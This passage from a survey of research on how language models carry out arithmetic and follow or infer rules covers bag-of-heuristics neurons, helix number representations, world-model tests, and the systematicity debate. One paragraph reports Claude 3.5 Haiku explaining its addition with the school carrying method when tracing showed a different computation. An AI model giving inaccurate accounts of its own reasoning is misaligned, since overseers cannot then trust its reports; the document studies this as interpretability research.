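These experiments show that a transformer can learn a compact algorithm from examples, but not that it must. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can produce different mechanisms even for this one task. The small network was also trained thousands of times on the same few thousand sums, and on nothing else. A language model is trained on sums scattered through web pages, and learns them with the same weights it uses for everything else.

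### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how four language models, mainly Llama 3 8B, do arithmetic. They used questions such as "226 - 68 =", which the model must answer in its next token. They patched in activity from other questions and found that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where neurons in the second half of the network then produce the answer. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the activity by adding a fixed list of numbers to that activity. In later layers, this addition can directly raise the scores of particular answers.

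When the model computes 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to an even first number, to a remainder after division or to a particular digit in a particular place. If one neuron raises the scores of answers between 150 and 180, another those of answers ending in 8, and a third those of answers with a 5 in the tens place, each raises the scores of many wrong answers, but only 158 has its score raised by all three. Nikankin and colleagues call the whole collection a bag of heuristics.

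The researchers reproduced most of the model's performance using about 200 neurons in each layer, or 1.5 per cent, while holding the other neurons in those layers at their average values. They sorted 91 per cent of these 200 or so neurons per layer into at least one type of heuristic. Each operator had its own set of important neurons, and any two sets overlapped by only about half.

The researchers then removed one type of heuristic at a time by setting its neurons to zero. On questions to which the heuristic applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and it fell less on other questions. If the model used a single rule for all subtraction, we would not expect damage to affect even numbers more than odd ones, or answers near 160 more than answers near 40. Accuracy did not fall further because other heuristics still supported the right answer. Removing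 neurons from several heuristics that all applied to the same question reduced accuracy much more. In Pythia-6.9B, another of the four models, removing 25 such neurons per layer reduced it almost to zero.

Pythia's developers released copies from different stages of its training, so the researchers could also check whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier method or were being replaced themselves. They found neither. The heuristics built up gradually from the earliest copy that could do arithmetic, with nothing resembling grokking, and those that survived to the end already accounted for most of the model's arithmetic performance at each stage.

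The account explains the model's mistakes less well. Nikankin and colleagues expected to find fewer heuristics supporting the right answer on questions the model got wrong. They found slightly more, although their combined effect was a little weaker. The categories are also loose, since the researchers chose them by eye. They assigned a neuron to a type if 60 per cent of its strongest responses fitted, so a neuron can also respond to something its label does not mention.

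### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar combination of partial answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a simpler stand-in for the network, whose features tend to respond to more recognisable things than single neurons do. They traced which features affected which others when the model completed "36+59=".

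One path estimated the size of the answer to 36 + 59. Features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers fed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which fed into one for sums near 92. Another path handled the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 6 and one for numbers ending in 9 fed into a feature for that combination, which supported answers ending in 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

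The model needs features for particular combinations because a unit responds only when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. If a unit took the two numbers directly, its weighted sums for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would have the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A unit that responded to both of the sums that equal 5 would therefore also respond to at least one of the others. The network needs an intermediate step, so it stores something like the table of single-digit sums that children learn.

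When the researchers suppressed the feature for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98, as one would expect if the size path still worked and the last-digit path were adding 9 to 9. But suppressing the feature for numbers ending in 9 gave 91, when the same reasoning, with 6 + 6, would suggest 92.

The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 also responded in text that contained no written sum. In a table of astronomical observations, it was active where a period had begun at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes, so the next number should be 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for adding two 9s changed the predicted year to 1998. The feature is more general than a remembered sum, because it covers any pair of numbers ending in 6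 and 9 and the model applies it in otherwise very different settings.

The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers found no sign of this standard school method in the computation. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own method for doing them directly. The model can therefore state the carrying rule, which fits its answer, but it does not appear to use the rule when it answers immediately.

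These findings come from close study of a few examples. Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may come from the tools rather than the model.

### Numbers on a helix

Circles like those in the small network turn up in language models too. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of numbers up to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that they could describe the activity for a number a with nine quantities: a itself, and

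cos(2πa ÷ T) and sin(2πa ÷ T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so this shape is called a generalised helix. A number's position on the T = 10 circle gives its last digit, while the T = 100 circle goes round once between 0 and 100. On the T = 10 circle, 36 is six tenths of the way round and 59 is nine tenths. Adding these gives one and a half turns, which is the position of every number that ends in 5. On the T = 100 circle, the two positions add up to 95 hundredths of a turn. The two circles give roughly the same information as the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

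To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers changed the first number in a question and then patched in activity for the original number. They measured how far this raised the score of the original answer when they used the full activity, only the nine helix quantities, or a general-purpose statistical summary of the same size:

| Question | Full activity | Helix | Statistical summary |
|---|---|---|---|
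| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, ignoring the remainder | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Whether a is odd or even | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| x in x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition and subtraction, the nine values describing the helix worked nearly as well as the thousands that make up the full activity. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the curve's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. Deleting the helix from the activity harmed addition about as much as deleting all the activity. For multiplication and division, the helix did worse than the general-purpose summary, so the model must also represent numbers in some other way.

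In GPT-J, attention heads carry the helices for a and b to the last position, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model uses the clock algorithm found in the small network. But they could not isolate the step that combines the two angles, and they only suppose that it uses the same trigonometric identity. They have shown the input and output of layers 14 to 18, but those layers could compute one from the other with a large set of heuristics.

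Nikankin and colleagues also studied GPT-J, so the two accounts partly describe the same neurons. One account describes a neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 as a heuristic, and the other describes it as a wave that repeats every ten numbers. The wave description is more compact but incomplete. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of the most influential neurons with sums of such waves, they kept about 75 per cent of the performance they got with the real inputs.

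The models make more errors than an exact clock would. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent of additions right with numbers up to 99, and all three models did worse as the numbers grew. Nikankin and colleagues found that GPT-J got only 23 per cent right with numbers up to 300, though some of that drop may be due to their barer prompt. Turning a dial should be no harder for 80 than for 20, so either the dials are imprecise or the models also use other heuristics.

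### The same sum in digits, words and code

A rule for multiplication should give the same answer whether the numbers appear in an equation, a line of Python or a word problem. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant*, compared these three formats in Llama 3 8B and two smaller models. Llama 3 8B got 96.9 per cent of 2,520 multiplications right when they were written as code, but 75.4 per cent of the same multiplications as equations and 65.3 per cent as word problems.

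The researchers identified the most important neurons separately for each format, and found that the lists overlapped most when they kept only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. For addition and subtraction, a few hundred shared neurons per layer recovered nearly all of the performance when the other neurons in the later layers were averaged out. Removing only the shared neurons greatly reduced performance in every format. The model therefore does much of its arithmetic with the same neurons however the question is worded.

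They also took questions that the model got right in one format and wrong in another. Copying the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one repaired more than 97 per cent of the failed additions and subtractions, and 80 to 85 per cent of the multiplications. Copying the same number of random neurons repaired almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared mechanism and not from a separate mechanism for each format. This conclusion seems too strong, because the copied neurons are in the later layers at the last position, where the model forms its answer. Much of the copied activity may simply be the answer, and copying that would correct the output whatever went wrong earlier.

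A neuron shared by all three formats can also behave differently in each. When the researchers labelled each shared neuron by the kinds of heuristic it carried out, the labels matched exactly across the formats for only 30.6 per cent of neurons on average, and for 53.9 per cent in addition problems. Partial matches were much more common, and far above chance. These neurons seem to be general-purpose components whose exact behaviour varies with the wording of the question.

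In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama 3 8B adds three numbers, a task in which a person would normally add two and then the third. They stopped positions from exchanging any information for roughly the first half of the layers, then let the last position read from the others for just two layers before cutting it off again. The model still correctly answered 99.5 per cent of the A + B + C questions it normally gets right, so it doesn't need to work out A + B at the position of B and pass the result along. The last position could still add the numbers one after another, but it has to do the whole calculation in its remaining layers.

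### When heuristics amount to an algorithm

A procedure made of partial steps is still an algorithm if the steps combine to give the right result every time. The school method of addition uses a memorised table of single-digit sums, and no single entry can add 36 and 59. Computer chips add with gates that each handle one or two binary digits. Nikankin and colleagues contrast a bag of heuristics with a genuine algorithm, but both can consist of small parts.

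Claude 3.5 Haiku adds using two paths, one for the last digit and one that estimates the size of the sum. If the last digit is always correct and the estimate is always less than 5 away from the true sum, the two paths together always give the right answer, because only one number with that last digit is so close to the estimate. The combination deserves to be called an algorithm as long as both conditions hold. If the last digit is correct but the estimate is off by between 5 and 15, the answer will be wrong by exactly 10. A model that adds this way should therefore make mistakes with the correct last digit and the wrong tens, a pattern we would have no reason to expect if it had memorised the sums.

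The combined votes of many heuristics can match the rule for addition on every input in a limited range, but are not guaranteed to match it outside that range. The school method repeats the same step for each column, so someone who can use it to add three-digit numbers can also add thirty-digit ones. A heuristic for answers between 150 and 180 does not help with a sum in the millions. To get that sum right, the model must have learned other heuristics for that range or must write the sum out column by column.

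The small network shares this limitation, although its method is a textbook example of an algorithm. It has a separate set of learned weights for each of its 113 numbers and could not handle a 114th. It can be said to have a rule because it treats every pair within the range alike, including the 70 per cent left out of its training, so five frequencies are enough to describe it. No one has found such a short description of addition in a language model. The helix comes closest, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* gives reason not to conclude that no short description exists just because no one has found one yet.

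The evidence suggests that these language models add using something between a general algorithm and a set of remembered sums. Many parts of their method are more general than remembered sums, but they work better on some inputs than on others. All of these experiments used models from 2021 to 2024 and made them answer immediately, so they provide little evidence about a current model that works through a sum in writing.

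### A board that no one showed the network

A model may have read the rules of addition in its training data, but some data contain only the effects of rules. In 2022, Kenneth Li and others trained a small transformer on lists of moves from randomly generated games of Othello, a board game in which each move can flip the opponent's discs. The network was given only the names of squares, without the board or the rules, yet almost all the moves it predicted were legal. Probes could recover the contents of each square from the network's activity. When the researchers altered that activity as if a disc had changed colour, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, so the network had evidently built an internal representation of the board and used it to predict moves.

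Others later found that a network of this kind tracks its board using many separate heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues remark that heuristics would be enough to predict legal moves reliably in a board game, but that no heuristic is likely to cover every possible result in arithmetic.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that a model's legal next moves are weak evidence that it has a coherent picture of the game. Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns, in which players drop discs until the board is full. Any move into a column that still has space is legal. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

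They propose two tests that use longer continuations. In the compression test, two different sequences lead to the same situation, such as two routes to the same street corner. The same continuations are legal after both sequences, so the model should accept the same ones after each. In the distinction test, the sequences lead to different situations, and the model should recognise which continuations are legal after one but not the other. The random Connect Four player fails the distinction test completely because it accepts every continuation after every sequence.

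### Taxi routes without a street map

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, such as "east" and "north". The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Some models trained on the shortest routes between pick-up and drop-off points, some on shortest routes with varying traffic, and some on random walks through the streets. The next turn the models predicted was legal nearly 100 per cent of the time. Models trained on shortest routes usually found the shortest route, and a probe could recover the taxi's current position.

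On the compression test, even the models trained on random walks scored only about 50 per cent, and those trained on sensible routes did much worse. The researchers also reconstructed the street map that each model's directions implied, and found streets with impossible orientations and flyovers crossing other streets. These errors mattered when the taxi had to leave its planned route. With forced detours at a rate of just 1 per cent, the share of valid routes from a model trained on shortest paths fell from nearly 100 per cent to about two thirds.

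The detours show a practical failure that the model's next-turn accuracy had hidden. The test of whether the model recovered the map is arguably severe, since people can give good directions in cities whose maps they would draw badly. A model passes only if it accepts exactly the legal continuations, and the researchers had to choose how improbable a turn must be before it counts as rejected. The detour result does not depend on that choice.

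A better defence of the networks is that their performance depends on how varied their training data is. In Othello, Vafa and colleagues compared a model trained on championship games with one trained on random legal games. Only the model trained on random games did well on the tests and coped with unexpected moves. Strong players avoid most legal moves, so a network can predict their games well without tracking the parts of the board that rarely matter. If a network that tracks the board with heuristics can pass these tests, the taxi models failed because their heuristics gave conflicting locations for the streets, not merely because they used heuristics.

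### Orbits without gravity

In 2025 Keyon Vafa and others asked a similar question about physics. They trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted new orbits very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet. Newton's law says that this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A network that had found the law while learning the orbits should have needed only a few examples. But this network's force predictions were poor, and when the researchers searched for a formula that summarised them, they got nonsensical laws that changed from one set of solar systems to another.

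This test measures what the network tends to learn next rather than what it already uses. A network can predict an orbit without computing forces, because it would do just as well by continuing Kepler's ellipse from the orbit's earlier points. The failure is therefore evidence against Newton's law as the guiding rule, but the network may still have found Kepler's.

Ziming Liu and others followed up on this in 2026 by having the network predict positions as continuous quantities instead of tokens, and adding noise to the positions it received during training. It then learned to fit ellipses. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, too few to fit an ellipse, its internal activity came to represent the Newtonian force. The same kind of network could learn either law, depending on how many past positions it received.

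## Rules given or inferred in the prompt, and how far they extend

Training produced the addition circuits and the internal Othello board, so any rules involved are stored in the networks' weights. A user can also give a model a new rule in the prompt, by describing it or by showing examples that follow it. A model with systematicity should apply that rule to every case the rule covers, including combinations that appeared neither in the prompt nor in training. Philosophers and psychologists have argued since 1988 about whether neural networks can do this, and how much it would prove if they did.

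### The systematicity argument

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn began with an observation about people: anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, reconstruct the argument roughly as follows:

1. Human abilities come in bundles. Whoever understands one sentence understands its structural relatives too.
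2. This is a basic feature of minds and not a coincidence, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. A symbolic system explains it. Such a system represents "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" as a formula like I(a, b, c), with one symbol for the relation and one for each person. If it can build that formula, it already has everything it needs to build I(b, a, c).
4. A neural network can respond correctly to the whole sentence without representing "Ann" or "introduced" separately. Nothing in its design guarantees that it can also handle the sentence with the names exchanged.
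5. Networks therefore do not explain systematicity. A network could implement a symbolic system, but then the symbolic system would provide the explanation.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) points out that the argument assumes only that nobody's understanding comes in isolated pieces. This is a weaker assumption than that people can understand infinitely many sentences.

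Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted from the start that a network could produce systematic behaviour, but they wanted an explanation of it. Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate this demand with a language that has just four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A lookup table with four entries would handle this language perfectly, and would probably be the most efficient way to do so. But if every speaker turns out to know all four sentences, the table doesn't explain why, because it could just as easily have three entries. Analysing the sentences into two names and a relation does explain it.

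One objection to step 3 is that someone could write a symbolic system in which the symbol *a* may only come first. That system would have I(a, b, c) but not I(b, a, c). Goodale and Mascarenhas concede this, but reply that the restriction is an extra complication that would need its own justification, so symbolic systems are systematic by default. A defender of networks might similarly reply that the right kind of training makes systematic behaviour the normal outcome, even though the architecture does not guarantee it.

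An explanation also matters in practice, because success on "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" is evidence about how the system will handle an untested sentence only if something in the system makes the two abilities occur together.

### A network that practised learning rules

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, defended networks using a test in which invented words translate into rows of coloured circles. For example, "dax" might mean red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. Three other words change the colours around them. "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, "blicket" puts the colours on either side of it in the order first, second, first, and "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it. "Wif blicket dax" is then green, red, green, and "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is blue, green, red, green. Lake and Baroni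 showed 25 people 14 examples and asked them to translate ten new phrases, which they did correctly 80.7 per cent of the time.

The network was a transformer with about 1.4 million weights. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 puzzles of this kind, each with a new, randomly generated set of rules, and gave it the examples and the question together as one input. "Dax" might be red in one puzzle and a command to repeat in the next, so storing its meaning in the weights would not have helped, and the network had to infer the meanings from the examples each time. Researchers call such training meta-learning, because it trains the network to learn from new examples.

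On the puzzle that the people had solved, Lake and Baroni's best network was right every time when they took its most probable answer, and 82.4 per cent of the time when they sampled answers according to their probabilities. It also made some of the same kinds of mistake as people, which is less surprising given that the researchers had mixed human-like mistakes into the training answers at about the rate people make them. They concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that a network with this kind of training also handled combinations of colours and animals that were missing from its examples.

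On two standard benchmarks, Lake and Baroni's method failed every time on longer outputs and on new sentence structures. They wrote that meta-learning alone would not let a network generalise to puzzles unlike those it had practised on.

### Two to eight times, but not nine

Goodale and Mascarenhas object that a high score does not explain systematicity, since nothing in the training guarantees it. They also argue that the network does not behave systematically. They tested the version that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers, kept the original examples, and replaced the question with 100 randomly generated phrases. They tried each phrase with every assignment of words to colours. The network translated 51 of the phrases correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

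The network failed on some phrases that closely resembled ones it could translate. With English words in place of the invented ones, it could translate "red surround red after red thrice" but got "blue surround red after red thrice" right only 46 per cent of the time. Shuffling the order of the examples, as Lake suggested to Goodale and Mascarenhas, raised the figure to 64 per cent. Even then, accuracy ranged from 41 per cent when the word being tested stood for yellow to 76 per cent when it stood for red, although the choice of colour should make no difference under any rule.

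The training puzzles contained only rules that produce between two and eight circles. The network could learn a new word that meant "repeat *n* times" if *n* was between two and eight, though less reliably towards the upper end. It could not learn to repeat something nine times, or to give it just once. It had learned something close to a real-life quus, a function that matches "repeat *n* times" from two to eight but no longer matches it above eight. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any fourfold repetition, it could not reliably repeat things four times, although it had practised three and five.

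Lake and Baroni do not appear to have published a reply, but they had anticipated the failure at nine. Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, argue that networks used to fail tests of systematicity because their training neither rewarded systematicity nor gave them practice at it. They accept that practice on one kind of problem will not carry over to a very different kind. This defence does not cover the 25 phrases that always failed, since those used the same rules as the phrases that succeeded.

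Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, retrained the network and tested it more closely within its practised range. The network answered 95.2 per cent of new questions correctly in the standard test, but 178 of the 200 grammars in that test used a combination of rule types that had already occurred in training, with new words and colours. It also scored above 93 per cent when a question applied a single rule of any practised length to single words. The decline that Goodale and Mascarenhas saw for longer repetitions therefore probably comes from combining rules and not from long rules as such.

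To test combination directly, Willkomm and colleagues gave the network examples of a word that reverses the order of two items and a word that preserves it, including phrases that used both. The network reproduced every example. They then asked about chains of three:

| Chain | Both parts right when asked separately | Whole chain right |
|---|---|---|
| reverse, preserve, reverse | 98.8% | 0% |
| preserve, reverse, preserve | 100% | 2.6% |

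For the chain in the top row, about 80 per cent of the answers would have been correct if all three words had meant "reverse". A system that worked out the inner part and then applied the outer rule to the result should not fail like this. Willkomm and colleagues infer that the network fits new symbols into patterns it has practised rather than deriving the answer from the rules. They do not know how people would do on the same chains.

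More practice might only raise the limit on how far models can extend rules, not remove it. *Compositional-ARC (2025)* extended Lake and Baroni's training to spatial puzzles. Willkomm and colleagues cite its finding that accuracy on three-step puzzles fell from 87 to 21 per cent when training no longer included demonstrations of two steps combined.

All of this concerns a tiny network with an input vocabulary of only eight invented words, six colours and two separators. A large language model has thousands of times as many weights and far more varied training. Irie and Lake point out that ordinary text often introduces a new term and then uses it in new combinations, so predicting such text rewards a model for learning the term quickly. Large models could therefore have the same kind of limit where it is much harder to notice, or they could have been trained on so many patterns that the limit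 rarely matters.

### What makes an object "wudsy"

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, tested whether large models can infer a rule from examples, using a task that psychologists had already given to people. The learner sees a few objects, such as a medium blue rectangle and a small green circle, says which of them are "wudsy", and then finds out the right answers. After 25 rounds, it has seen about 75 objects. The task has 112 rules. For 34 of them, an object's own features settle the matter, as in "blue or small, but not both". The other 78 depend on the rest of the group, as in "the same colour as another object". The table shows accuracy on the last quarter of the objects:

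| Learner | Rules about the object alone | Rules that depend on the group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 95.3% | 75.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |
| GPT-2 (14 rounds only) | 70.3% | 70.9% |
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |

The larger models matched or beat people on rules about single objects. Their scores on the other rules are unimpressive compared with that of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019 that got 70.9 per cent, perhaps largely by giving the more common answer. People found these rules hard too.

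In another experiment, Loo and colleagues told GPT-4 to write down the rule it had inferred before labelling each new group. For rules about single objects, its labels matched its written rule 96.3 per cent of the time, but its final written rule was equivalent to the true one in only 44.1 per cent of cases, compared with 82.4 per cent for a program that searches through logical formulas. For rules that depend on the group, GPT-4 never wrote an equivalent rule, while the program found one in 22.7 per cent of cases.

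GPT-4 tended to write rules that listed the features that had accompanied the right answer so far. When the true rule was "not a circle", it wrote "triangle or rectangle". The two rules are equivalent if every object is a circle, triangle or rectangle, but they give opposite answers for a hexagon. When the true rule was "one of the smallest", it wrote a long list of sizes and shapes that accounted for just 35 per cent of the labels it had already seen.

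Writing the rule down also lowered GPT-4's accuracy, from 98.7 to 93.4 per cent on rules about single objects and from 73.7 to 68.7 per cent on the others. The drops are small and have no error bars, but they make sense if the model can label some objects correctly without having the right rule, because once it has written down a wrong rule, applying it produces wrong labels.

Loo and colleagues also trained Gemma 7B further on people's answers, including their mistakes. It then accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in people's answers to new lists of objects, more than the best existing symbolic model. It did about as well on twenty rules left out of the training, which were mostly new combinations of familiar parts. But the extra training made almost no difference on two rules about which colour was in the majority or the minority, an idea that none of the training rules had used.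 Lake and Baroni's network similarly handled new combinations of what it had practised but not new elements.

### Invented languages

A model can fail to infer a rule that it would have no trouble applying. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) removed the need for inference by describing the rules of invented languages in plain English. They gave no examples and asked models to write in those languages. They chose rules that go against the usual patterns of English, so that a model relying on familiar word sequences would get them wrong. A search of eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from the prompts and answers found only one match, in unrelated contexts. The models were GPT-4o, OLMo-2, Llama-3 without any post-training, and Qwen3 with and without written reasoning. Each produced 50 outputs per rule.

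In one set of tasks, the prompt listed pairs of letters that are rare in English. Some prompts presented the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it, while others gave the same list but asked for a story in English. In GPT-4o's stories, rare pairs made up a median of 57 per cent of all letter pairs in the new language and 0.2 per cent in English. OLMo-2 and Qwen3 with reasoning showed the same contrast. These three models were therefore responding to what the prompt said about the letters, not merely repeating letters they had just seen. Llama-3 hardly used the rare pairs in either case.

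Another rule required the models to follow every verb with an irrelevant one ending in "-qw". All the models produced some of these pairs, but the added verb was often close in meaning to the original. A stricter version required the added verb to be unrelated and feel random. The verbs in each pair then became less similar, but the models marked fewer of them correctly.

The hardest tasks were translations that combined about fifteen rules or more. In one, "-qw" marks the past tense in the first language and the future in the second, so copying the ending into the translation changes the meaning. In the most difficult, the correct answer consisted mainly of numerals and punctuation and shared no characters with the prompt. Zimmerman and colleagues scored the outputs by how many short character sequences they shared with the correct answer, from 0 for none to 1 for a complete match. Qwen3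 with written reasoning had a median of 0.65 and occasionally produced a perfect translation. GPT-4o came next with 0.06, so the same Qwen3 model without written reasoning must have scored no higher. OLMo-2 and Llama-3 scored 0.

Qwen3's result is the clearest evidence here that writing out the steps matters, because the other comparisons are between models that differ in many ways. Even with reasoning, its typical translation was some way from correct. Zimmerman and colleagues also found rare letter pairs in stories that were supposed to be in ordinary English, and outputs that started well but then became repetitive.

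Zimmerman and colleagues dispute the view that language models only reproduce superficial statistical patterns, and their results are strong evidence against it. The results are weaker evidence that the models follow rules in the strict sense, where a rule covers every case alike, because the study counted a model as following a rule if its outputs moved in the right direction. A model that marks half the verbs it should mark has clearly used the instruction, but we cannot predict from the instruction which half it will mark. The models tested are also old by the standards of late 2026.

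### A hole in the addition table

In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) investigated why a rule stored in the weights may be less dependable than one written out. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on sums of two numbers up to 99. When they trained it on a random 70 per cent of the sums, it got all the others right, which seemed to show that it had learned to add.

They then removed a block of 441 sums, those in which both numbers lie between 40 and 60, and trained the model on the rest, over 95 per cent of all the sums. The model still got the removed sums near the edge of the block right, but it failed on those in the middle, where no similar sum had appeared in training. This hole did not appear when the block was half as wide. Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 also had holes.

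Addition modulo 113 gave the same result. The small network that learned this addition had trained on a random sample of pairs, so every new pair was close to some it had seen. Hu and colleagues trained a network in a similar way but left out a region of pairs, and it remained much less accurate on new pairs than on training pairs.

They call this behaviour case-based reasoning and define it by its dependence on nearby training examples. The model could be comparing each new sum with stored ones, but it could also be using heuristics that each cover a range of numbers. These would also fail on the missing range if training never adjusted the ones needed there. In either case, a test on randomly chosen sums overstates the model's ability to add.

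Next, they trained the model to write out the addition column by column. The model now answered 42 + 43 correctly but failed on 47 + 48, where the tens column requires 4 + 4 + 1. That step occurs only when both numbers are in the forties and the units carry, so removing the block had removed every example of it. Writing out the steps had reduced thousands of sums to a much smaller number of column steps, and the model could do a sum if it had seen each step. But it could not work out the missing step from 4 + 4 = 8 and 8 + 1 = 9.

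### Reciting the rule at each step

The worked columns showed the model what to write without explaining why, so Hu and colleagues put a short Python program for column addition into the prompt. They trained models to quote the line they were carrying out, apply it, and write down the new value of every variable before moving to the next. All the training sums had one to five digits.

Llama-2-7B could then add nine-digit numbers with 91.1 per cent accuracy, compared with less than 40 per cent after learning from worked columns alone. GPT-3.5 needed only 100 training examples to get more than 95 per cent of twelve-digit sums right. Because the procedure was in the prompt, neither model had to store one for twelve-digit addition. The weights had to supply only the ability to carry out one line at a time, which is the same for the twelfth digit as for the second.

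The remaining errors differed from the holes. Hu and colleagues report that the models always chose the right line of the program but sometimes carried it out wrongly. For example, when the line was to remove the last number from the list 9, 0, 7, 6, 9, 3, 7, a model occasionally removed two. These errors became more common as the numbers got longer.

Small slips add up over a long calculation. If each column succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

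probability of a correct sum = *p* to the power of the number of columns

An accuracy of 95 per cent on twelve digits corresponds to about 99.6 per cent per column. At that rate, a model would get only 65 per cent of hundred-digit sums right, and fewer if slips become more frequent with length, as they did here. Both models date from 2023, so the digit counts are out of date, but the pattern of errors helps tell the mechanisms apart. A model that relies on remembered cases fails in particular regions, such as sums near 50 + 50, and may fail there every time. Errors in following a written procedure occur at unpredictable places, are more common in longer calculations, and may disappear if the model tries again. Checking also helps more with these errors, because the written steps show where the calculation went wrong.

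A model can avoid mistakes in applying a rule by writing a program and having a computer run it. The computer carries out the last step as reliably as the first, so how far the rule extends no longer depends on the model's training. The model can still write the wrong program or copy a number incorrectly. It can also write a correct program for the wrong rule. If GPT-4 had turned "triangle or rectangle" into code, for example, the program would have misclassified a hexagon.

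## What models can say about the regularities they follow

After learning which objects were "wudsy", GPT-4 labelled most of them correctly but often wrote down the wrong rule. A model can follow a regularity that it cannot state, and it can also state a rule but fail to apply it. Asking a model what it will do is the easiest way to predict its behaviour, but either mismatch can make its answer misleading.

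### Grammar in probabilities and in answers

A model can show that it knows some grammar by giving correct sentences higher probabilities, or by answering a question about them. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, compared the two in 101 languages, using 121,305 minimal pairs that test whether verbs and participles agree with their subjects. In the direct test, they checked which sentence of each pair the model found more probable. In the other, they showed the model both sentences, asked which was grammatically correct and told it to reply only with "1" or "2". Guessing would score about 50 per cent on either test. They measured the difference in post-trained models:

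inarticulate gap = accuracy by probability − accuracy when asked

A model might do badly on the second test because the question format confuses it. As a control, Chen and Jumelet calculated the same difference for base models, which have had no post-training and so little practice at following instructions. The table shows both for Gemma 3, in the seven languages with the most text on the web (including English and Russian) and the 36 with the least:

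| Size | Most text, post-trained | Most text, base | Least text, post-trained | Least text, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 4B | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 12B | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 27B | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The gap almost closes as the models grow in the languages with the most text. In the languages with the least, it is small at every size, but only because the models have little knowledge of these languages. Even the post-trained 27B model prefers the correct sentence just 61.7 per cent of the time. The base models have larger gaps than the post-trained ones, which suggests that the question format causes much of the difficulty. Subtracting one gap from the other would not isolate the effect of the format, because post-training gives a model practice with questions and also changes its probabilities.

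That second effect can make the gap misleading. Post-trained Gemma 4 31B has a gap of −0.06 over all 101 languages, which means it does better when asked than by probability. The gap is negative because post-training lowered its accuracy by probability from 85.6 to 76.1 per cent, while its accuracy when asked fell only from 84.4 to 82.3 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B is a clearer example of a model whose answers do not reflect what it knows, scoring 79.2 per cent by probability and 57.3 per cent when asked.

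The test shows whether a model can turn its knowledge into an explicit judgement, but a model that replies "1" or "2" has not stated a rule of agreement. Chen and Jumelet also switched off written reasoning, so the test covers only immediate judgements.

### Words that models recognise but cannot produce

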